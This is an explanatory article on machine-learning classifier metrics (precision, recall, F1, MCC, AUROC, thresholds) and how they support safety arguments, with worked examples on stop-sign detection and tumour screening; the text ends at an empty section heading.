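# Performance metrics for machine-learning classifiers and their use in safety arguments

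## What is a classifier, and what is a safety argument?

A classifier is a model that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes. Many classifiers have just two classes and decide, for example, whether a scan shows a tumour, a road scene contains a stop sign, or a message to a chatbot asks for help with a weapon. By convention, the class that people want to catch is called "positive", even when it is something bad, and the other is called "negative". Developers test a classifier on examples whose classes they already know and count its right and wrong answers. Ratios of those counts, such as precision, recall and error rates, are called performance metrics.

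Researchers use these metrics to compare models. Manufacturers and regulators also cite them to argue that a system is safe enough to use, but the argument requires a good deal of reasoning beyond the metric itself. Following that reasoning takes a little knowledge of machine learning and safety engineering.

### From an input to a label

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) describes a machine-learned model as a function f from a space X of possible inputs to a space Y of responses. A learning algorithm, rather than a programmer, constructs this function from training data. For a classifier, the training data are inputs paired with their correct labels, and the algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs closely match those labels. If the input comes from a camera, it is a grid of pixel values, with more than six million values in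 one high-definition colour frame.

Most classifiers first compute a score, often a number between 0 and 1, which is higher when the input resembles the positive training examples. They then compare the score with a decision threshold to assign a label. With a threshold of 0.5, an image that scores 0.83 is labelled "stop sign" and one that scores 0.31 is labelled "no stop sign". Somebody has to choose the threshold, and changing it changes which errors the model makes.

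Good results on the training data prove little, because a model can fit quirks of those examples and then fail on new ones. Developers therefore reserve some labelled examples, the test set, and never train on them. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) recommend a stricter separation in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*. Their method, AMLAS, is a process for building the safety argument for a machine-learned component alongside the component itself. The development team trains on development data and chooses among candidate models with internal test data, but it does not use a third set, the verification data, until it considers a model fit for release. This separation is useful because a team that tries forty models on the same images and keeps the best has partly selected for luck on those images.

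Verification data in AMLAS also over-represent difficult but realistic cases. This is a good way to find weaknesses, but a miss rate measured on a set full of fog and half-hidden signs does not estimate the miss rate on an ordinary road.

### The four outcomes

Suppose a developer runs a stop-sign classifier on 10,000 test images, 500 of which show a stop sign. Each answer has one of four possible outcomes, and engineers record the number of each in a table called a confusion matrix.

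| | Classifier reports a stop sign | Classifier reports no stop sign |
|---|---|---|
| **Stop sign present** (500 images) | 475 true positives | 25 false negatives (misses) |
| **No stop sign present** (9,500 images) | 76 false positives (false alarms) | 9,424 true negatives |

Some writers swap the rows and columns of these tables, so it helps to check the headings first. The standard metrics are all ratios calculated from the four cells. Recall, for instance, is the share of real stop signs that the classifier detects, here 475 out of 500, or 95%.

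The two kinds of error lead to different accidents. After a miss, a car may enter a junction at speed, whereas after a false alarm it may brake unnecessarily and the driver behind may run into it. A single "percentage correct" figure combines both kinds of error.

Before anyone can fill in the table, they have to decide what counts as a correct response. A vehicle's sign detector usually draws a box around the sign as well as naming it, and Pai counts a response as a hit only if both the box and the label are correct. Every other response to an image containing the sign is a miss. The location matters because, as Paterson and colleagues point out, a sign beside a motorway junction may apply only to vehicles that are leaving, and a car that places it on the main carriageway could stop there. People usually draw the reference boxes by hand and make mistakes, so part of a measured error rate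 can come from mistakes in the reference data.

### Hazards and safety cases

Safety engineers start from the harm and work backwards. The road-vehicle standard ISO 21448 (International Organization for Standardization, 2022) defines a hazard as a potential source of harm caused by hazardous behaviour "at the vehicle level". Under this definition, a car failing to stop at a junction is a hazard, but a mislabelled image is not. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, so a frequent nuisance and a rare catastrophe can both be unacceptable.

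A safety objective is the highest acceptable probability of a hazardous event, per hour, per flight or per use. In civil aviation, where engineers speak of "failure conditions" instead of hazards, the permitted probability falls as the worst credible effect becomes more severe. For a minor condition, such as one that causes some discomfort to passengers or slightly more work for the crew, Pai gives a limit of one in a thousand per flight hour.

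Any such number assumes certain operating conditions, the stated range of environments and uses for which the developer claims safety. Vehicle engineers call this range the operational design domain. For a sign detector, Paterson and colleagues list rain from none to high, fog, the angle of glare, the ambient light, damage to the sign, and obstruction of up to half the sign. A claim of safety on British roads within that range does not cover a blizzard.

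A safety case, also called an assurance case, is a "structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) adopts this common definition. Standards and regulations for nuclear energy, medical devices and air-traffic control already require this document.

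Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), writing for the safety consultancy Adelard, divide a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is an assertion about a property of the system. Evidence is factual material, such as a test result. An argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. The main claim, that the system is adequately safe, is too vague for evidence to support or refute directly, so engineers break it into sub-claims until they reach ones specific enough to check against evidence.

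The running example of Paterson and colleagues, a camera and detector that must report stop signs to a self-driving car, shows the parts at a small scale:

| Part of the case | Content in the stop-sign example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The detector meets the safety requirements that the vehicle's safety analysis gives it, within the stated operating conditions. |
| Sub-claim about misses | The detector reports a stop sign on the car's path, in its correct location, in 95% of the frames where one exists within 80 metres. |
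| Sub-claim about false alarms | The probability of reporting a stop sign on the route where none exists is below 1% in each frame. |
| Evidence | Results on verification images that the developers did not use, with a record of what those images contain. |
| Argument | The images represent what the camera will meet on the road, and detections at this rate let the car recognise the sign in time to stop comfortably. |

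Most of the problems are in the last row. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend that people writing a safety case look for "defeaters", reasons why a claim might not hold. Some defeaters are grounds for believing that the claim is false, while others only weaken the support for it. The stop-sign example contains several of the second kind. The images come from Germany, but the car will drive in the United Kingdom. They were also taken with a different camera from the car's. Heavy rain appears too rarely in them, so the developers add synthetic images. Paterson and colleagues address each point (for instance, they remove the irrelevant signs and compare the two cameras), but someone who read only the test results would not learn about these problems.

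### Component performance and system safety

Paterson and colleagues separate the claims that AMLAS supports from claims about the reliability or performance of machine learning, because safety is "inherently context-sensitive". A safety claim makes sense only for a particular system containing the classifier, the classifier's role in that system, the environment, and the hazards present. For example, a detector with 95% recall on a test set has the same score whether it is used in a depot shuttle that moves at walking pace with an attendant on board or in a car that approaches junctions at 80 km/h with nobody at the wheel, but it is more dangerous in the car.

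Other parts of the system can compensate for a weak classifier. Hawkins and colleagues tell engineers to account for redundancy, because a backup component that does not use machine learning may reduce what the machine-learning component has to achieve. They also tell engineers to consider the people involved, who may catch the classifier's errors or may trust the automation too much and miss them. Engineers therefore set the requirement before choosing a metric. In one example from Hawkins and colleagues, the component must identify pedestrians on or close to a crossing when the car is 50 metres away, and engineers then translate that requirement into measurable quantities.

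Pai's case study shows how the severity of a detector's failure can depend on whether a person is also watching. The system uses a camera on a taxiing aircraft to detect No Entry signs and warns the crew if the aircraft approaches a restricted area. The pilot is already watching for the signs, so the warning is extra protection in case the pilot is distracted, and the safety assessment ranks its loss or malfunction as minor. Without the pilot, the same missed sign would presumably rank as more severe, and the same detector would have to meet a stricter objective.

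Test counts for a camera are also usually per image, while the hazard concerns a car's whole encounter with a sign. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers 80 metres in just under six seconds, so a camera that takes ten frames a second photographs the sign more than fifty times during that approach. If the detector misses 5% of frames at random, it will almost certainly detect the sign before the car reaches it. If the misses cluster, for example because branches hide certain signs, the same 5% can consist of a few signs that the detector never finds.

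The terminology is not settled. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) reserves "performance" for metrics such as recall and uses "reliability" for the probability that a safety-relevant component behaves correctly in a given situation. Its method divides the operating conditions into situations, such as combinations of weather and lighting, and estimates reliability separately for each. A single overall failure probability can hide situations in which failure is more likely, as it is for a vision system in heavy rain compared with clear weather. Reliability in this sense is closer than a test score to what a safety case needs, but it still describes only a component. A car can brake too late on a wet road even if its detector works perfectly.

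### Working as built and still wrong

A road vehicle can behave hazardously without any fault in its hardware or software, for example because it cannot perceive its surroundings correctly. ISO 21448 covers hazards of this kind, while a separate standard, ISO 26262, covers faults such as loose cables, overheating chips and programming errors that crash the software. ISO notes that hazards without faults are particularly relevant to machine learning. In one of its examples, an emergency braking system with no faulty parts mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on a highway. ISO calls the cause a performance insufficiency, a limit on what the technology can do that contributes to hazardous behaviour under particular conditions.

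Later documents on AI in cars distinguish insufficiencies in a system's function or output from hardware failures. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2024) lists "output insufficiencies" alongside systematic errors and random hardware errors. A worked example from BSI, the British standards body, concerns a component that identifies traffic signs. It covers only errors from functional insufficiencies and assumes that engineers handle hardware and execution-platform failures elsewhere.

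Performance metrics count the errors of a classifier that works as built. If a cable failed during the test, the developers would replace it and run the test again. Metrics can also miss what ISO calls an insufficiency of specification. ISO gives the example of an uncommon road sign that the system cannot process because the specification omits it. If the designers never thought of that sign, the test set probably has no picture of it, so the problem will not appear in the confusion matrix.

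It may seem odd to give a probability of failure to something that is not breaking down. Pai explains why one can. A model that has stopped learning is deterministic: the same input always produces the same answer, so a wrong answer will be wrong every time that input recurs. The chance comes from the inputs. Let e(x) equal 1 if the model answers input x wrongly and 0 if it answers correctly, and let P(x) be the probability that x comes up in use. Then, summing over all possible inputs,

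P(failure) = Σ e(x) · P(x)

The first factor is a property of the model, and the second is a property of the environment where it is used. For example, a detector that misses every stop sign in thick fog and finds all the others has a 2% miss rate where 2% of the signs it encounters are in thick fog. The same model has a 20% miss rate on a coast where 20% of the signs are in thick fog.

In conventional aircraft systems, engineers verify probability targets only for hardware. For software, they require a rigorous development process, with more rigor where a failure would be more severe. Pai departs from this practice by assigning a failure budget to insufficient performance of the learned component. In his fault tree, a diagram that traces a hazard back to its possible causes, this insufficient performance appears as a basic event alongside random hardware failures.

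A safety argument based on a confusion matrix therefore needs three steps: from test counts to a rate, from the rate to operation, and from operation to harm. The invented detector had 475 hits out of 500, which is exactly 95%, and a slightly unluckier draw of images would have put it below the requirement. A test only estimates the true rate, so the argument must include how far off the estimate could be. To apply the rate to operation, the developer has to show that the test images match what the camera will encounter, in kind and in frequency. German photographs with too little rain are not enough to show this by themselves. To get from operation to harm, the developer has to analyse the car and the road to find out how many missed frames add up to a missed sign, whether a map or a human driver makes up for it, and how often other traffic is crossing the junction when the car fails to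 stop.

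## What does each standard metric measure?

Suppose a hospital uses a classifier to screen 10,000 scans for tumours. Of these scans, 100 show a tumour, so the prevalence (the share of cases that are positive) is 1%. The classifier catches 95 of the tumours and misses 5. It also wrongly flags 99 of the 9,900 healthy scans. All the standard metrics combine these counts: 95 true positives (TP), 5 false negatives (FN), 99 false positives (FP) and 9,801 true negatives (TN).

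| Metric | Formula | Value here | Safety question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all cases | 98.96% | How often is the classifier right? |
| Error rate | (FP + FN) / all cases | 1.04% | How often is it wrong? |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 95% | What share of the dangerous cases does it catch? |
| False negative rate | FN / (TP + FN) | 5% | What share of the dangerous cases gets through? |
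| Specificity | TN / (TN + FP) | 99% | What share of the harmless cases does it leave alone? |
| False positive rate | FP / (TN + FP) | 1% | What share of the harmless cases sets off an alarm? |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 49% | How likely is it that an alarm is real? |
| Negative predictive value | TN / (TN + FN) | 99.95% | How likely is it that an all-clear is correct? |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 0.65 | Does it find most positives without too many false alarms per hit? |
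| Balanced accuracy | (recall + specificity) / 2 | 97% | Does it do well on both classes, whatever their sizes? |
| Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) | (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √[(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)] | 0.68 | How closely do its labels follow the true ones? |

### Accuracy and the two error rates

The classifier's 98.96% accuracy is slightly lower than the 99% achieved by a program that reports "no tumour" for every scan and so finds no tumours. The program misses the 95 tumours the classifier detects but avoids its 99 false alarms, so it gets four more cases right. The gap can be much wider. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) constructs a screening model that catches 80 of 100 positives among 10,000 cases and raises 495 false alarms. The model's accuracy is 94.9%, about four percentage points below that of a program that never raises an alarm.

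The reason is clear when accuracy is written as a weighted average:

accuracy = prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × specificity

At a prevalence of 1%, recall has only 1% of the weight in accuracy. An accuracy figure therefore means little unless the developer also reports the share of the largest class, which is the accuracy of a program that always predicts that class.

The same equation gives a reviewer a way to check a developer's report. As Baygin and colleagues show, anyone who knows the accuracy, recall and specificity from one test can solve for the prevalence in the test set:

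prevalence = (accuracy − specificity) / (recall − specificity)

For the tumour classifier, this gives (0.9896 − 0.99) / (0.95 − 0.99) = 0.01, which is the correct value. But if the developer rounds the accuracy to 99.0%, the answer is zero.

Recall covers only the positive cases, so it leaves out false alarms. A program that raises an alarm on every scan has a recall of 100%. Recall also counts every miss equally, whether the five missed tumours are slow-growing or aggressive. The false positive rate leaves out misses. A low rate can also still mean many false alarms, since 1% of 9,900 healthy scans is 99, more than the number of tumours that the classifier found. Developers can usually improve either rate by moving the decision threshold, which makes the other worse, so a claim about one is informative only if the other is reported too.

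### What an alarm or an all-clear means

Recall and specificity start from the true class, while precision and negative predictive value start from the classifier's output. A radiologist looking at a new scan knows the output but not yet the true class, so *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) calls precision and negative predictive value more clinically relevant.

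The tumour classifier raises 194 alarms, of which 95 are real, so its precision is 49%. A radiologist who checks every flagged scan will find a tumour about half the time. Precision does not count missed tumours, so a classifier that correctly flags a single scan has a precision of 100% even though it misses the other 99 tumours.

The negative predictive value of 99.95% looks better than it is, because 99% of these patients had no tumour in the first place. Even the program that never raises an alarm has a negative predictive value of 99%. It is more useful to compare the risk before and after the test. An all-clear lowers the probability of a tumour from one in 100 to about one in 2,000, a twentyfold reduction.

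### F1, balanced accuracy and the Matthews coefficient

Some metrics combine several of these figures. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall (2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)), so it is low if either is low. If the classifier flagged every scan, its recall would be 100% and its precision 1%. Their ordinary average would be about 50%, but F1 would be about 2%.

The weighted form lets the user give recall more or less importance than precision:

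F_β = (1 + β²)TP / [(1 + β²)TP + β²·FN + FP]

With β = 1 this is F1. With β = 2, each miss counts four times as much as each false alarm in the denominator, and the tumour classifier scores 0.80. With β = 0.5 it scores 0.54.

The F1 formula does not include true negatives. Baygin and colleagues demonstrate the consequence by holding the hits at 90, the misses at 10 and the false alarms at 10 while raising the number of true negatives from 0 to 10,000. F1 stays at 0.90, even though the classifier wrongly flags every negative case at the start and only about one in a thousand at the end. F1 also depends on which class the developer calls positive. If "healthy" were the positive class in the tumour example, the same predictions would give an F1 of 0.99 instead of 0.65.

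Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and specificity. Medical writers often use the equivalent Youden's index, which is recall + specificity − 1. Since each class contributes half of the score, a classifier that never raises an alarm gets only 50%. But balanced accuracy doesn't account for how common each class is, so it doesn't measure how many false alarms there will be. A classifier with a balanced accuracy of 97% can have a precision of 49%, or much less.

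The MCC is the ordinary correlation coefficient between the true labels and the reported labels, coded as 0 or 1. It ranges from −1, when every answer is wrong, through 0 for guessing, to 1, when every answer is right. It uses all four counts, and swapping the names of the classes does not change it. It has no simple interpretation as a frequency, so a reader cannot work out from an MCC of 0.68 how many tumours were missed. The formula gives 0/0 for a program that never raises an alarm. Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, assign 0 in that case, and Baygin and colleagues leave it undefined.

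### How prevalence changes precision

Suppose that the hospital moves the classifier from a clinic where one patient in 100 has a tumour to a general screening programme where one in 10,000 does. Recall is still 95% and the false positive rate is still 1%. Write r for recall, f for the false positive rate and π for prevalence. A randomly chosen scan contains a tumour and sets off an alarm with probability rπ. It is healthy and sets off an alarm with probability f(1 − π). Precision is the probability of a tumour given an alarm, and Bayes' rule gives it as the share of all alarms that come from tumours:

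precision = rπ / [rπ + f(1 − π)]

At π = 0.01 this is 0.0095 / (0.0095 + 0.0099), or 49%. At π = 0.0001 it is 0.000095 / (0.000095 + 0.009999), or 0.94%. At the lower rate, a million scans contain 100 tumours, and the classifier catches 95 of them while raising 9,999 false alarms. A radiologist would have to look at about 106 flagged scans to find one tumour.

Odds make the mental arithmetic easier. An alarm multiplies the odds of a tumour by r/f, which is 95 for this classifier. That raises the odds from 1:99 to 95:99 in the clinic and from 1:9,999 to 95:9,999 in the screening programme. To reach 50% precision at the lower prevalence with the same recall, the developer would have to cut the false positive rate to about one in 10,500.

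The table shows how the other metrics behave when only the prevalence changes.

| | 1 positive in 2 | 1 positive in 100 | 1 positive in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 99% | 49% | 0.94% |
| Negative predictive value | 95.2% | 99.95% | 99.9995% |
| Accuracy | 97.0% | 98.96% | 99.0% |
| F1 | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.02 |
| MCC | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.09 |
| Balanced accuracy | 97% | 97% | 97% |

The first column describes a balanced test set, with as many positives as negatives. Developers often build such sets because real positives are so scarce that a random sample would contain too few. The measured precision then depends on how many negatives they include, and 99% on the balanced set corresponds to less than 1% in the screening programme. Balanced sets also make important differences between classifiers hard to see. If the false positive rate doubles from 1% to 2%, precision falls only from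 99% to 98% on the balanced set, but it halves in the screening programme.

A balanced set is still useful for measuring recall and the false positive rate. The developer can then use Bayes' rule to calculate precision from those two rates and the prevalence expected in use. This works only if the positives and negatives in the test resemble those in the field. The verification data in AMLAS does not, because it is deliberately difficult.

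ADNEX, a published model that doctors use to estimate the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, shows how prevalence can mislead people who compare scores. Van Calster and colleagues evaluated it on 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour. At the commonly recommended threshold, ADNEX caught 414 of the malignant tumours and flagged 164 of the 460 benign ones. Its recall was 95%, the same as that of the invented screening classifier, but its false positive rate was 36% instead of 1%. Its F1 was still much higher, at 0.82 against 0.65, because nearly half of the women in the study had cancer. Even the MCC, at 0.63 for ADNEX and 0.68 for the screening classifier, reflects little of the difference in false positive rates. The comparison shows that F1 scores from populations with different prevalences cannot rank two classifiers. It does not show that ADNEX is a poor model, since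 telling two kinds of ovarian tumour apart may be a much harder task.

### More than two classes

A car's classifier may have to distinguish pedestrians, cyclists, vehicles and empty road. Developers handle this by treating each class in turn as positive and all the others as negative, which gives every class its own recall, precision and F1. They then often average the results, and the kind of average matters:

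- Macro F1 is the plain average of the per-class F1 scores, so every class counts equally.
- Weighted F1 weights each class's score by its number of cases.
- Micro F1 adds up the TP, FP and FN counts over all classes and then applies the F1 formula once.

If every case has exactly one true class and gets exactly one label, micro F1 equals accuracy. A cyclist mislabelled as a pedestrian is a miss for the cyclist class and a false alarm for the pedestrian class, so total misses and total false alarms both equal the number of errors. Micro F1 therefore reduces to correct answers divided by all answers.

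Baygin and colleagues apply these averages to 1,000 cases in three classes of 800, 150 and 50. Micro F1 is 0.89 and weighted F1 is almost the same, but macro F1 is 0.71 because the smaller classes score lower. F1 is 0.94 for the largest class, 0.73 for the middle one and 0.44 for the smallest. If the smallest class is pedestrians, the micro F1 of 0.89 barely reflects how well the classifier recognises the people the car is most likely to hurt. Macro F1 falls further when a small class scores badly, but it can still look acceptable if the other classes do well. It also weights all classes equally, so errors on litter bins can lower it as much as errors on children.

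Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues (2022), in *Metrics Reloaded*, therefore recommend checking each class separately even when a multi-class metric summarises the whole. Their guidance for biomedical image analysis came from a consortium of 73 experts who reached agreement through repeated surveys and workshops. Where some confusions are worse than others, they generally recommend expected cost. The developer assigns a cost c_ij to labelling a case of class i as class j and adds up

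expected cost = Σ c_ij × (share of all cases that belong to class i and get label j)

Accuracy counts all misclassifications equally, even though mistaking a pedestrian for a cyclist can do far less harm than mistaking a pedestrian for empty road.

### Counting detections in an image

The formulas so far require a fixed list of cases, each of which gets one label. An object detector searches an image and draws boxes around the objects it finds. We can still count its hits, misses and false alarms, but not its true negatives, because there is no definite number of places where it correctly drew nothing. Maier-Hein and colleagues conclude that accuracy, specificity and any other metric that needs true negatives are invalid for object detection.

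Take an invented detector that processes 1,000 scans containing 200 lesions. It draws 260 boxes, of which 180 match a lesion and 80 do not. Its recall is 90% and its precision is 69%. To calculate a false positive rate, someone might divide each scan into 100 squares and count every square without a lesion as a negative, which gives a rate of about 0.08%. With 1,000 squares per scan the rate would be about 0.008%, although the detector has not changed. Developers avoid this arbitrary choice by reporting

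false positives per image = FP / number of images

which is 0.08 here, or one false box in every 12 or 13 scans. Unlike precision, this figure does not depend directly on how many lesions the scans contain. It does depend on how much each image shows, so a rate from close-up photographs does not apply to wide views of a road. A safety engineer also has to convert it into a rate over time. At ten frames a second, 0.01 false detections per frame amount to 360 an hour, and the car will need some way of not braking for each of them.

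The counts also depend on a rule for deciding when a box matches an object. A common measure is intersection over union, the area shared by the drawn box and the reference box divided by the total area they cover. If both boxes are 100 pixels square and one is 30 pixels to the side of the other, the value is 7,000 / 13,000, or 0.54. This is a hit if the required value is 0.5, but if the required value is 0.6, the box counts as a false positive and the object as a miss. The developer must also decide how to count two boxes on one object, and a recall figure for a detector is incomplete without these rules.

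Counting pixels instead of objects does not solve the problem. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023), a companion to the *Metrics Reloaded* guidance, warns against using pixel-level metrics for detection tasks. Suppose a scan contains one lesion of 10,000 pixels and three of 50 pixels each. A program that outlines only the large one finds 98.5% of the lesion pixels but misses three of the four lesions.

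### The dispute over single-number summaries

A single number makes it easy to rank many models, and F1 has been popular for this purpose since the 1990s. F1 ignores true negatives, so it suits tasks such as document search, where it doesn't matter how many irrelevant documents the system correctly left out. It also works for object detection, where there are no true negatives.

Chicco and Jurman argue that everyone should prefer the MCC to F1 and accuracy for ordinary two-class problems. In one of their constructed examples, a classifier finds 90 of 91 sick patients but also labels all 9 healthy people as sick. Accuracy is 0.90 and F1 is 0.95, but the MCC is −0.03, which correctly indicates that the classifier cannot tell the groups apart. They claim that the MCC is high only if the classifier gets most of the positives and most of the negatives right. In *The Matthews correlation coefficient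 (MCC) should replace the ROC AUC* (2023), they propose it as the standard metric for all two-class problems.

This claim fails when positives are rare. Compare the tumour classifier with an invented rival that raises no false alarms but finds only 48 of the 100 tumours:

| | Original classifier | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Missed tumours | 5 | 52 |
| False alarms | 99 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 98.96% | 99.48% |
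| F1 | 0.646 | 0.649 |
| MCC | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Balanced accuracy | 97% | 74% |

Accuracy, F1 and the MCC all rank the rival higher, although it misses more than half of the tumours. Each metric implies an exchange rate between missed tumours and false alarms. For the original classifier, catching one more tumour offsets 1 extra false alarm under accuracy, about 2 under F1, about 3 under the MCC and 99 under balanced accuracy. These numbers come from the formulas and the class sizes rather than from medicine, and for F1 and the MCC they also depend on how good the classifier already is.

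Chicco and Jurman's evidence from real data has the same weakness. They trained several classifiers to recognise colon cancer from the gene activity of 62 people. Gradient boosting had the highest MCC, with a recall of 85% and a specificity of 69%. Nearest neighbours scored higher on F1 and accuracy, with a recall of 92% and a specificity of 52%. Chicco and Jurman treat the ranking by F1 and accuracy as misleading, but at the proportion of cancer cases in their data, nearest neighbours avoids one missed cancer for roughly every 1.3 extra false alarms, and many doctors would accept that trade. The order of the two methods is also uncertain, even after averaging over ten repetitions, because each test set had only about a dozen people.

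Other papers report more technical problems with the MCC. *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection* (2026) describes it as more robust than many standard metrics but warns that it can become unstable when positives are extremely rare. In the simulations of *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts* (2025), the decision threshold that maximises F1 for a moderately good model rises from about 0.55 to 0.99 as prevalence falls from one in 100 to one in a million, and the threshold that maximises the MCC changes almost identically. A team that tunes a model for either score on data with the wrong prevalence will therefore choose the wrong threshold for use.

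Van Calster and colleagues object to all of these summary metrics and argue that a metric should be "proper", meaning that no model can score better on average than one that gives the correct probabilities. F1, accuracy and the MCC fail this test at most thresholds that doctors would use. In their study, the ADNEX tumour model gave probabilities that were too low, and there were 23% more malignant tumours than it predicted. Correcting the probabilities improved recall but worsened accuracy, F1 and the MCC, so a team that selected models by those three scores would have kept the uncorrected version.

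Their alternative is to state the exchange rate openly. Net benefit is one metric that does this:

net benefit = TP / all cases − w × FP / all cases

Here w is the harm of a false positive divided by the benefit of a true positive. The recommended ADNEX threshold implies that doctors accept up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each cancer they treat correctly, so w is 1/9. With the same weight, the original tumour classifier has a net benefit of 0.0084 and the rival 0.0048. The rival would have the higher net benefit only if catching a tumour were worth fewer than about two false alarms. Doctors can debate how many false alarms a caught tumour is worth more easily than they can debate an MCC of 0.69.

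Balanced accuracy is better justified for choosing an LLM judge, a language model that labels other models' answers, for instance as violating a safety rule or not. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends it for this purpose when developers want to know which of two models breaks the rule more often. If a judge has recall r and false positive rate f, it flags a share f + (r − f)π of the answers, where π is the true share of violations. The measured difference between the two models is the true difference multiplied by r − f, which is Youden's index, so a judge with a higher index preserves more of the difference. This justification holds only if the judge makes errors at the same rates on both models, and it does not help someone who has to act on an individual flagged answer.

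Recent guidance mostly rejects the idea of one best metric. *SoftMCC* (2026), which builds on the MCC, acknowledges that metrics contain different implicit trade-offs and that rankings can change with the metric. Maier-Hein and colleagues recommend choosing several complementary metrics to suit features of the problem, such as class sizes and the relative severity of errors. ROADMAP, a later taxonomy described in *AI metrics taxonomy aims to standardise medical evaluation*, lists 207 metrics for medical AI, so developers can easily pick one that makes their model look good. Van Calster and colleagues, in *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (*The Lancet Digital Health*, 2025), recommend reporting recall and specificity only as descriptive additions to measures of ranking, calibration and net benefit.

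The case for reporting both error rates in a safety argument is strong. With recall, the false positive rate and the prevalence in use, an engineer can calculate every two-class metric in this section and estimate how many misses and false alarms to expect. From an F1 of 0.65 alone, the engineer cannot tell whether the classifier misses 5 tumours in 100 or 52.

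## How is the decision threshold chosen?

A recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 1% describe a classifier at one setting of its decision threshold. At a lower setting, the same classifier would miss fewer tumours and raise more false alarms. Ten invented scans, in order of the score that a classifier gives them, are enough to show the trade:

| Score | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
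|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True class | tumour | tumour | healthy | tumour | tumour | healthy | healthy | tumour | healthy | healthy |

Every scan that scores above the threshold sets off an alarm, so each threshold gives different counts:

| Threshold | Misses | False alarms | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 3 | 0 | 40% | 0% | 100% |
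| 0.75 | 3 | 1 | 40% | 20% | 67% |
| 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| 0.35 | 1 | 3 | 80% | 60% | 57% |
| 0.25 | 0 | 3 | 100% | 60% | 63% |
| 0.05 | 0 | 5 | 100% | 100% | 50% |

The recall and false positive rate in each row form an operating point. Three of the thresholds are poor choices on these scans. At 0.75 the classifier misses the same three tumours as at 0.85 and adds a false alarm. At 0.35 it raises as many false alarms as at 0.25 but misses a tumour. At 0.05 it finds no more tumours than at 0.25 but raises two more false alarms. The choice among 0.85, 0.50 and 0.25 depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, which can't be determined from the scores.

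### From scores to curves

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which radar engineers developed during the Second World War, plots recall on the vertical axis against the false positive rate on the horizontal axis for every possible threshold. The curve starts at the bottom left corner, where the threshold is so high that no scan sets off an alarm. As the threshold falls past each scan's score, the curve moves up by one fifth if the scan shows a tumour and right by one fifth if it is healthy, because there are five of each. In this example, the path is up, up, right, up, up, right, right, up, right, right. It ends at the top right corner, where every scan sets off an alarm. A perfect classifier's curve goes straight up and then straight across, while guessing gives roughly the diagonal.

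The area under this curve is the AUROC. The plot divides into 25 squares, one for each pairing of a tumour scan with a healthy scan, and a square lies under the curve when the tumour scan has the higher score. That is true of 20 squares, so the AUROC is 0.80. In general,

AUROC = P(a random positive scores higher than a random negative)

with ties counting as half. In the data that Van Calster and colleagues used, ADNEX had an AUROC of 0.91. Given one woman with a malignant tumour and one with a benign tumour, it therefore assigned the higher probability to the malignant one 91% of the time.

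The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall. With the scans in the same order, the precision on reaching each tumour is 1/1, 2/2, 3/4, 4/5 and 5/8. The mean of these five values, 0.84, is the average precision, a common estimate of the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC).

Prevalence affects average precision but not AUROC. If the test set had ten healthy scans for every one in the table, with the same scores, the AUROC would still be 0.80 because the same fraction of pairs would be ranked correctly, but average precision would fall to 0.53. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 at any prevalence and an average precision about equal to the prevalence.

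### Two classifiers with the same AUROC

Suppose a national screening programme examines a million healthy scans and 1,000 scans with tumours. Its radiologists have time for about 1,000 false alarms, so the false positive rate can be at most 0.1%. The programme can choose between two invented classifiers:

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Recall at a false positive rate of 0.1% | 80% | 0.5% |
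| Recall at a false positive rate of 20% | 84% | 99.9% |
| Average precision in this programme | 0.36 | 0.005 |

Classifier A scores 80% of the tumours above nearly all healthy scans but cannot distinguish the other 20% from healthy tissue. Classifier B scores nearly all the tumours above 80% of the healthy scans but cannot distinguish them from the other healthy scans. Within the radiologists' limit, A finds 800 tumours and B finds 5. If the programme could check 200,000 false alarms, B would be better, finding 999 tumours compared with about 840 for A.

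Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues simulated a similar pair of classifiers in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets* (2024). The full AUROC could not distinguish the two, but a partial AUROC, the area under the curve up to a false positive rate of 10%, could. That limit is still a hundred times too high for the screening programme, for which recall at a false positive rate of exactly 0.1% is a more direct measure.

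Van Calster and colleagues object to partial areas because a requirement such as "at least 90% recall" can lead to very different thresholds, depending on the prevalence and the other error rate, and so has no basis in decision theory. The same objection applies to a cap on false positives chosen because it is a round number. The objection is much weaker when the cap comes from a real limit, such as the hours radiologists have available.

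### Areas and safety claims

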